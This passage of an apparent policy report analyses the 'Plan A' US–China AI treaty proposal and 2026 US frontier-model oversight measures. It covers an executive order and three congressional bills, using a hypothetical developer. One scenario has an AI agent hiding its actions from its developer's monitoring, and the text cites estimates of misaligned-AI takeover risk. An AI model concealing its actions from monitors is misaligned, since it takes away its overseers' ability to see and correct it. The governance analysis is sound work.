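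This estimate depends heavily on how efficient training becomes. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, as it has lately, then after five years training a model with today's frontier capability would take only 0.02–0.04% of today's devices. Assuming eight billion devices, that is 1.6 to 3.3 million, and criminals have secretly taken over that many computers before. Linking them well enough to train a model would still be very hard. The largest decentralised run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices. Plan A also tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, so the threefold rate may be too pessimistic under the treaty. The safety of leaving laptops unregulated would then depend on governments restraining research, which is harder than counting chips.

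The comparison with medicines is convincing for factories and buyers, which would mostly face more paperwork. It fails for data centres because, unlike medicines, their chips process users' private messages and a foreign government could make them stop working. Even a prescription database is tolerable for privacy only because a prescription reveals a small part of someone's life.

Alexander answers that AI companies already watch their users. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier, after about a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police and the company decided not to. Alexander notes that Plan A calls for consumer AI services that keep no records of conversations. One of the main disputes is over how many conversations that would cover.

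### No procedure for settling disputes

The most pointed critique, the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, supports the requirement to publish research. But it argues that Plan A is only half an agreement, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see and destroy each other's compute and barely explains how they would decide what to allow.

Plan A relies mainly on published research to make rules. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes governments looking at one another's work, discussing anything they dislike and perhaps banning it. In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on a model that keeps learning while people use it. Such a model could be very valuable, but safety tests examine a model before release, and this one may later become something the testers never saw. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American ones want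 a ban. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

The critic objects that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. A government would want to know the procedure before it let a rival cripple its economy. The critic suspects that Plan A omits one because any rule that suited the United States would not suit China. Two members that disagree can't form a majority, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

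One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed it. Even without one, they think the two governments would be better off seeing each other's research than they are now. That seems right as far as it goes, since the governments are less likely to panic if they know what they are arguing about. The World Trade Organization is also a mixed example. Its appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, which shows that a procedure doesn't bind a great power that no longer wants to follow it. But the lack of an agreed procedure is more serious here, because a tariff dispute gives the parties years to argue, while a dispute over a training method might leave them weeks.

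### Would China sign?

In the story, China signs partly because it is losing. The United States has better models and more compute, and China's leaders fear what an American superintelligence might do to them. The critic thinks they may not believe they are losing. The American lead in AI is about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident rising power that doesn't expect to lose might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

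The author conceded that this would significantly weaken the case for China joining, but added that it would give the United States more reason to want a treaty. In general, the country that is behind wants a treaty more. That is not very reassuring, because the country that is ahead also has to sign.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes the resulting dilemma. The terms that would attract China, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to offer. If the treaty kept America well ahead, Beijing would see it as a way to enforce American superiority. Better inspections don't help, because they show whether a country is keeping the terms, not whether the terms are fair.

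Mowshowitz grants that an acceptable bargain would be hard to find, but notes that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible beforehand. He expects both sides to gain a great deal from an agreement if AI becomes as powerful as the authors think. A treaty therefore seems most plausible after a frightening accident, or when neither government is sure who is ahead.

### How much AI use would stay private

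Plan A says inference should stay private even though research becomes public. The critic thinks this promise is weak. To check that nobody is secretly training a model, the plan would put optical taps on data centres' connections, and governments could physically read the traffic as ordinary text. Plan A expects nearly the whole economy to run on AI by then, so anyone who can read all the traffic could see how people run their businesses, plan their election campaigns and deal with their private troubles.

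Some use would have zero data retention, meaning the AI company does not store users' prompts or the model's answers. According to the critic, the plan sets three worldwide caps. The middle one allows "probabilistic" zero data retention, which presumably means that monitors keep a random sample. The table compares the caps with one another and with the story's forecast of 60 billion H100-equivalents worldwide in 2034.

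| Kind of AI use | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined | Largest possible share of compute in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% | 100% |

So even if people fully used the two more private categories, those categories would make up less than 0.2% of the world's compute in 2034.

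The plan may be somewhat better for privacy than these shares suggest, because much of the compute would run robots, factories and research instead of conversations. Divided among 8.3 billion people, the cap on the middle category gives each person 17 minutes a day on one H100. A chip can serve many users at once, so that might be enough for ordinary questions to a modest model. The fully private category gives each person about one second, and the critic adds that only comparatively weak models could run in it.

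Fixed caps would also matter less as the supply of chips grew. The two more private categories together make up about 36% of the 280 million H100-equivalents that the story implies for the treaty's first year. By 2034 the world would have over 200 times as much compute, and under the same caps these categories would cover almost none of it.

The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Another reader pointed out that the American government can in theory already obtain conversations with hosted models. But it normally has to demand them from a company and give a reason, as a further comment noted, and it would not have to do either with a tap on the line.

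The author also conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of private use. If so, the plan's most intrusive features are not essential to it. When someone objected that open weights would let terrorists engineer pandemics, the author replied that this would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst.

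### Destroying compute and nuclear deterrence

Plan A deliberately slows research on algorithms more than the production of chips, because governments can shut down a data centre but nobody can withdraw an algorithm once people know it. This lets the economy benefit from AI, but it also builds up an enormous stock of chips. If the treaty collapsed, a country could immediately use them all to develop superintelligence. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that takeoff could then be faster than if there had been no treaty. This risk hardly matters to someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely anyway, but for someone who puts the chance at 10%, the treaty could make things much worse.

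Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine that neither side will strike first if both would be destroyed. American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from America. The two countries would also put their new data centres where the rival could easily reach them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the treaty broke down, each country would lose its new compute without anyone having to die.

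Nuclear deterrence has an advantage over this arrangement because a missile launch can be seen. American and Russian radar stations watch for missiles, and each government knows that the other would notice an attack. A dangerous advance in AI can't be detected this way. The critic compares detecting one to learning of a missile launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Some breaches would be clear, such as expelling the inspectors or seizing a data centre. It would not be clear whether a country was running a secret project, or whether a disputed new training method was safe.

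A threat that kills nobody is easier to believe but also easier to carry out, and the critic worries that a government might do so for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are both worth 100, and that 40 of the American economy and 20 of the Chinese one depend on AI chips. If China triggered the mutual destruction of those chips, its economy would fall to 80 and America's to 60. China would be poorer than before but a third richer than America. There is no comparable temptation to start a nuclear war, because even the winner would lose its cities. The critic also thinks Beijing might fear an unstable American president who could end the treaty in an afternoon.

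Some readers would avoid the problem by limiting the world to far fewer chips. In a comment on the AI Futures Project announcement, one proposed that the treaty should dismantle the most advanced chip factories and the machines used in them. A country that broke out of the treaty would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them. One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain a much larger advantage in a world that had given up its other chips.

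### Keeping the controls and dropping the safeguards

A commenter on the critique objected more generally that every plan to control AI without concentrating power has an otherwise identical version in which the people in charge keep the power for themselves, and that governments able to carry out the first would always prefer the second. Plan A without zero data retention is an example, since China and the United States could enforce all the chip rules and let the privacy rules lapse.

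The objection is strong because some parts of the treaty are better protected than others. Each government has an excellent reason to stop the other from training superintelligence in secret, and the plan gives it inspectors and a switch. Neither has much reason to stop the other from reading the conversations of its own citizens. One reader suggested that competition might help, because several European governments would want to use a European company's AI for state secrets and would audit it to make sure none of the others was listening, which could protect ordinary customers too. The critic doubted that foreigners would be allowed to use such a service, and expected more from small privacy companies, which often rely on open weights.

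Alexander answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies whose citizens can see how companies train AI, is much less bad than a single dictator. He added that governments could abuse the alternatives to Plan A in the same way. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers a race, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would last. Alexander himself expects governments to adopt most of the plan's restrictions before long, and for worse reasons.

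The commenter thought that only Plan S, an indefinite halt, could avoid concentrating power, and one of Plan A's authors has called it a serious proposal and possibly a better one. Under Plan S, governments would have less AI with which to oppress people, but they would still have to find and close large data centres, and they could use the inspections selectively.

### Weighing catastrophe against permanent tyranny

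The dispute can be written as an inequality. A treaty is worth having if

(p₀ − p₁) × C > (q₁ − q₀) × T + K

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an AI catastrophe without and with the treaty, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be. Likewise, q₀ and q₁ are the chances of permanent authoritarian rule without and with the treaty, and T is how bad such rule would be. K is the treaty's ordinary drawbacks, such as more expensive chips, inspections and delayed medicines. The left side is the treaty's benefit from preventing catastrophe, and the right side is its drawbacks.

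The numbers below are only illustrative and are based on C = 100, T = 80, K = 0.5 and a 10% chance of catastrophe without the treaty.

| Catastrophe risk with treaty | Authoritarian risk without treaty | Authoritarian risk with treaty | Left side | Right side | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5% | 8% | 4.0 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 6% | 5% | 11% | 4.0 | 5.3 | No |
| 8% | 5% | 8% | 2.0 | 2.9 | No |
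| 6% | 5% | 4% | 4.0 | −0.3 | Yes |
| 6% | 0% | 8% | 4.0 | 6.9 | No |

The last row shows a common mistake. The treaty is the same as in the first row, but it looks like a bad bargain because the risk of permanent authoritarian rule without it is assumed to be zero. That risk is not zero, because a government or company that won an unregulated race might establish such rule. The fourth row shows the authors' view, in which dispersing AI among ten companies makes tyranny less likely than a race would.

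The chance of collapse belongs in p₁. Suppose the treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points if it holds, but raises it by two if it collapses and leaves a huge stock of chips. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average cut is two points, as in the third row.

The answer also depends on how bad tyranny would be. Permanent rule with vast suffering might be worse than extinction. If T were set at 150 for that reason, the right side of the first row would rise to 5 and the treaty would no longer be worth having.

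Lifland's estimates make the choice look much easier. He puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 75% in a race and 28% under Plan A, a fall of 47 points. With the same values for C, T and K, the risk of authoritarian rule would have to rise by 58 points to outweigh that benefit. Compared with domestic regulation alone, Plan A still lowers the chance of takeover by 27 points. Someone who thinks the treaty would lower it by only one point should reject the treaty if it raised the risk of authoritarian rule by even two-thirds of a point. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents is therefore about how dangerous AI is, even when they seem to be arguing about liberty.

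If every great future is one without a takeover, his figures also imply a 30% chance under Plan A that humans avoid a takeover but things don't go very well, compared with 15% in a race. Authoritarian rule is only one of the ways that could happen, but the treaty could make it more likely even without giving rulers new powers, because humans would be more likely to remain in charge.

The same inequality can be applied to each part of the plan. The tight caps on private use look hard to justify, because they greatly increase what a government can see, and the author says the plan would work reasonably well with far more privacy. The case for banning open weights is more evenly balanced, since lifting the ban might let terrorists make a pathogen before defences are ready. In the plan's scenario, the treaty is not politically feasible until 2028 or 2029, which leaves some time to develop inspection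 devices that can detect training without letting anyone read the conversations.

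## The White House review framework and the bills in Congress

Plan A needs a treaty with China, but the United States already reviews some of its own frontier models before release. President Trump set up the review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, ten days before the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. The review is formally voluntary, and members of Congress have proposed giving the government explicit legal powers instead.

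### What the executive order set up

Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. Several technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The president's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency, decides this after consulting other officials.

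The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model is covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer could also work with officials to choose those partners.

The order covers only hacking, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. It also leaves out what happens if the tests find something alarming. The government can have the model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it, but this limit doesn't require officials to reach a decision.

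Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). In mid-October the administration still had not published it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether a developer that took part could still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, which helped test Fable before its release and would get less warning of what new models can do if developers could not share them.

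### What happens to a company that declines

The order itself imposes no penalty on a company that declines, and one clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

Two other clauses make the promise less reassuring. One preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's export powers. The other gives no one a right to enforce the order in court. A company that declined a review and then received an export letter would therefore have to challenge the letter under export law, which gives it few grounds to do so.

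No company seems to have tested this by publicly refusing a review. The best evidence of what would happen is Emil Michael's remark, quoted earlier, that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". The Fable order is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had let the government test the model before release and its customers lost access anyway. The order shows instead that cooperating doesn't protect a company, whereas someone with a real licence can rely on it until officials lawfully withdraw it.

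"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the large American companies that host their models, since they could lose foreign customers, foreign staff or federal contracts. It is a poor description for developers that publish their weights, because a letter sent after publication achieves little, and for Chinese developers, who don't need the US government's goodwill in the same way.

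On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. It therefore concerns how companies run themselves, whereas the June order provides for examining what their models can do. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but no court can enforce it. A company could leave without breaking the law, but it would be defying an administration that has already switched off one company's product.

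### Three proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its main sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the *FRONTIER Act*.

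Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published the third proposal on 1 October. Her National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the proposal was still a framework at the end of November and had not been introduced as a bill.

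| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | National AI Charter framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Companies that offer others a system with over $100 million in training compute and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Every "AI company", a term the framework doesn't define |
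| What it requires | Safety and incident reports from all; yearly audits of large developers; a licensed outside verifier for the largest | The ability to cut off users and shut the system down; incident reports within 15 days | A charter, renewed every ten years; federal approval of high-risk systems before release |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, for emergency orders | The Homeland Security Secretary | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more; a new authority for the rest |
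| Penalties | Usually up to $1 million a day per violation; $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order | Loss of the charter and civil penalties |
| Appeal | A hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final | A petition to the department within 48 hours, and review by the D.C. Circuit | None described |
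| When an order expires | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, with renewals | Never | Not stated |

A developer counts as large under the FRONTIER Act if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and received more than $50 million in revenue. The top tier starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue. The bill would impose duties on these developers and, in return, stop states from imposing their own on the same subjects. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 among the laws this clause targets (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Jayapal would instead let states set stricter rules.

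None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in September. In August, Lieu wanted his bill to pass before the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The next Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill still unfinished then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

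Support doesn't divide neatly by party either. In June, Lieu and two other House Democrats rejected the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. They thought it did "not meet the enormity of the moment", in the words of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026).

### One company under three laws

Suppose a company called Norwell is worth $40 billion. Over three years it has spent $12 billion on AI and taken in $6 billion, including $2.5 billion last year from a hosted model. In January it tests a more capable successor and finds signs that the new model could help an amateur make a pathogen.

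**Under the FRONTIER Act**, Norwell is in the top tier, so an outside verifier already has access to its staff and unredacted records. The verifier must report on the company at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. If the verifier thinks such a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's release and Norwell's own use of it, without a prior hearing if the danger is too urgent for one.

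If nobody finds an imminent danger, Norwell publishes a safety report and releases the model without asking permission. The FRONTIER Act would therefore usually only subject the company to inspection, but it could stop a model before anyone was hurt.

**Under the AI Kill Switch Act**, Homeland Security could not act in January, because the warning came from structured testing. Suppose Norwell then releases the model, and in March a customer's agent, told to finish a job overnight, hides some of its actions from Norwell's monitoring system. The department could then order Norwell to restrict the model or shut it down, even though nobody was harmed, because this kind of concealment is a "covered incident".

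The order would have to be proportionate, and a full shutdown would be hard to justify here. But if the department did order one, the order would have no expiry date. Norwell might also argue that the bill doesn't apply to its new model because the model had earned nothing the year before. The bill would let Homeland Security settle such arguments by redefining the covered companies and systems every year.

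**Under Jayapal's framework**, Norwell could not operate until Congress approved its charter. The government would then test each high-risk model in its own facilities and decide whether Norwell could release it. If Norwell owned its data centres, it would have to give up either the data centres or its models. Jayapal confirmed that Amazon would face this choice, according to *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026). Of the three proposals, only this one could prevent Norwell from operating at all, however safe its models were.

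The FRONTIER Act would require a newcomer with $400 million of spending and $30 million of revenue to publish a safety report and report incidents if it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. The Act would also let Commerce suspend the model, but it would not require the company to have an auditor or verifier. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the company, but the company would still need a charter from Jayapal's new authority.

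Jayapal compares her charters to those of banks, but national banks get theirs from the Comptroller of the Currency, an official in the Treasury, not from a vote of Congress. Congress did charter the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. In 1832 the renewal became an election issue, President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, and the bank lost its national charter. An AI company whose chatbot had embarrassed the majority party could expect political opposition when its charter came up for renewal.

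### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want regulators to supervise the largest developers as companies, because rules about models can miss a small but capable one like o1-mini, and rules about uses don't cover what happens inside the laboratory. Regulators would decide which companies to cover by a feature such as their spending on AI research, then examine how those companies manage risk across everything they build. Bank examiners similarly review a bank's capital and controls without approving every loan.

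Research spending is a better indicator of who is working at the frontier than any single training run, and a rule based on it leaves out universities and start-ups without needing an exemption. This approach also suits a regulator that is still learning what to look for, because a regulator with regular access to a company can notice dangers that no statute listed. Its weakness is that it misses a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. More companies will be able to do this as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

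The FRONTIER Act follows this advice only partly. It classifies developers by revenue and spending, but its duties mostly concern models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A successor to o1-mini trained with less compute would be exempt from those duties even if OpenAI made it. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and so could not extend the duties to models that reach dangerous capabilities with less compute.

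Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a public-private regulator modeled on the securities industry's. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members, inspects American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, and a broker who loses a case can appeal to the commission and then to a federal court.

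A similar body for AI could pay enough to hire people whom developers also want, and a new president could not replace its inspectors overnight. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it depends little on any one of them. Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers, and a regulator that got a fifth of its budget from one of them might hesitate to expel it. Brokers must join FINRA to deal with the public, so compulsory membership of an AI equivalent would be a form of licensing by a private body.

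### Political punishment and harm nobody can pay for

The Cato Institute's essay argues that when officials have discretion without published rules, they can use it to punish companies they dislike. Judge Lin's ruling on the Pentagon and Anthropic supports this, although the D.C. Circuit saw the motive differently. The June review carries the same risk because its threshold is classified. If the NSA covered one company's model but not a rival's equally capable one, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was technical or political. Companies might avoid criticising the government even if no official threatened them.

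The opposing argument is that AI could cause harm that nobody could pay for. If Norwell's model helped cause a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, selling the whole company would cover only 4% of the cost, so Norwell's owners would bear little of the risk they created. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* that governments already set conditions for entering industries such as banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, and have done so for a long time.

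Both arguments seem largely right, and they conflict less than they appear to. Cato objects to unexplained and unreviewable power. The argument from harm requires that somebody be able to stop a dangerous release in time, and a government can do that without having to approve every release.

American merger law offers a middle course. Companies must tell the government about large mergers and normally wait 30 days, and an agency that wants to block a merger generally has to go to court. A developer could likewise announce a model, hand it over for testing and release it after 30 days unless officials gave reasons to stop it. An official who wanted to hurt the company could not do so just by failing to act.

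The FRONTIER Act has no such waiting period, which is probably its worst gap. A developer may publish its safety report at the moment it releases a model. If the release includes the weights, a suspension an hour later would bind the developer but not the people who had already downloaded them. Verifiers might give an earlier warning, but only the very largest developers would have to use them. The voluntary review under the June order is better timed but covers only hacking.

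### Safeguards on the regulator

**Published criteria.** The government could publish the abilities that trigger a review and still keep the individual questions in its hacking tests secret. That secrecy makes sense, since developers could otherwise train models to pass the tests. The FRONTIER Act handles criteria fairly well. It defines catastrophic risk in the law and would make the Secretary explain a final order in writing, apply any testing methods the department had published, and state what would end the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act is looser. Its "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe an ordinary malfunction.

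When officials miss a deadline, the outcome should favour the developer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company can ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but it loses if the department doesn't answer within five days. Congress could reverse that rule except in a continuing emergency, so that officials would have to review the request in time to keep a model offline.

**Judicial review.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can request a hearing at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence, but the Secretary also decides the outcome, within 30 days of the request. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order. Commerce suspended Fable for 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length could begin and end before any judge examined the evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to the D.C. Circuit without waiting for a final order. A court working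 at the pace of Judge Lin's injunction could review an emergency suspension within two or three weeks if the law required it.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on expiry dates. A provisional order ends after 45 days at most, and a final order ends after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. Congress could combine these limits with the quicker route to court in Lieu's bill. Even with both safeguards, the government could still suspend Norwell's model on the day it learned of the pathogen.

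The NSA director decides which models the June review covers, and the agency reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos itself. An agency that breaks into foreign computers has reasons to want early access to a good hacking model, and perhaps to want others to wait. The order calls for limits on how the government uses what developers hand over, but a civilian laboratory with no interest in using the model would be a better tester, and the Pentagon could still advise it.

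Private verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have a different conflict of interest, because the developer hires them. A verifier known for harsh reports might lose business to a more lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and by letting the Under Secretary revoke their licences. Congress could go further and have the department assign a verifier to each developer, at the developer's expense.

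The FRONTIER Act also tries to stop officials from using older laws to bypass it. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a developer's use or release of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground.

The clause is valuable but easy to get around. Officials could send another export letter and cite foreign acquisition of American technology instead of catastrophe. The clause also would not cover the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, because that rested on control over military operations. A tighter version would forbid officials from using export or procurement law to withdraw a hosted model from the public, whatever reason they gave, but would still let the Pentagon buy its AI from another company.
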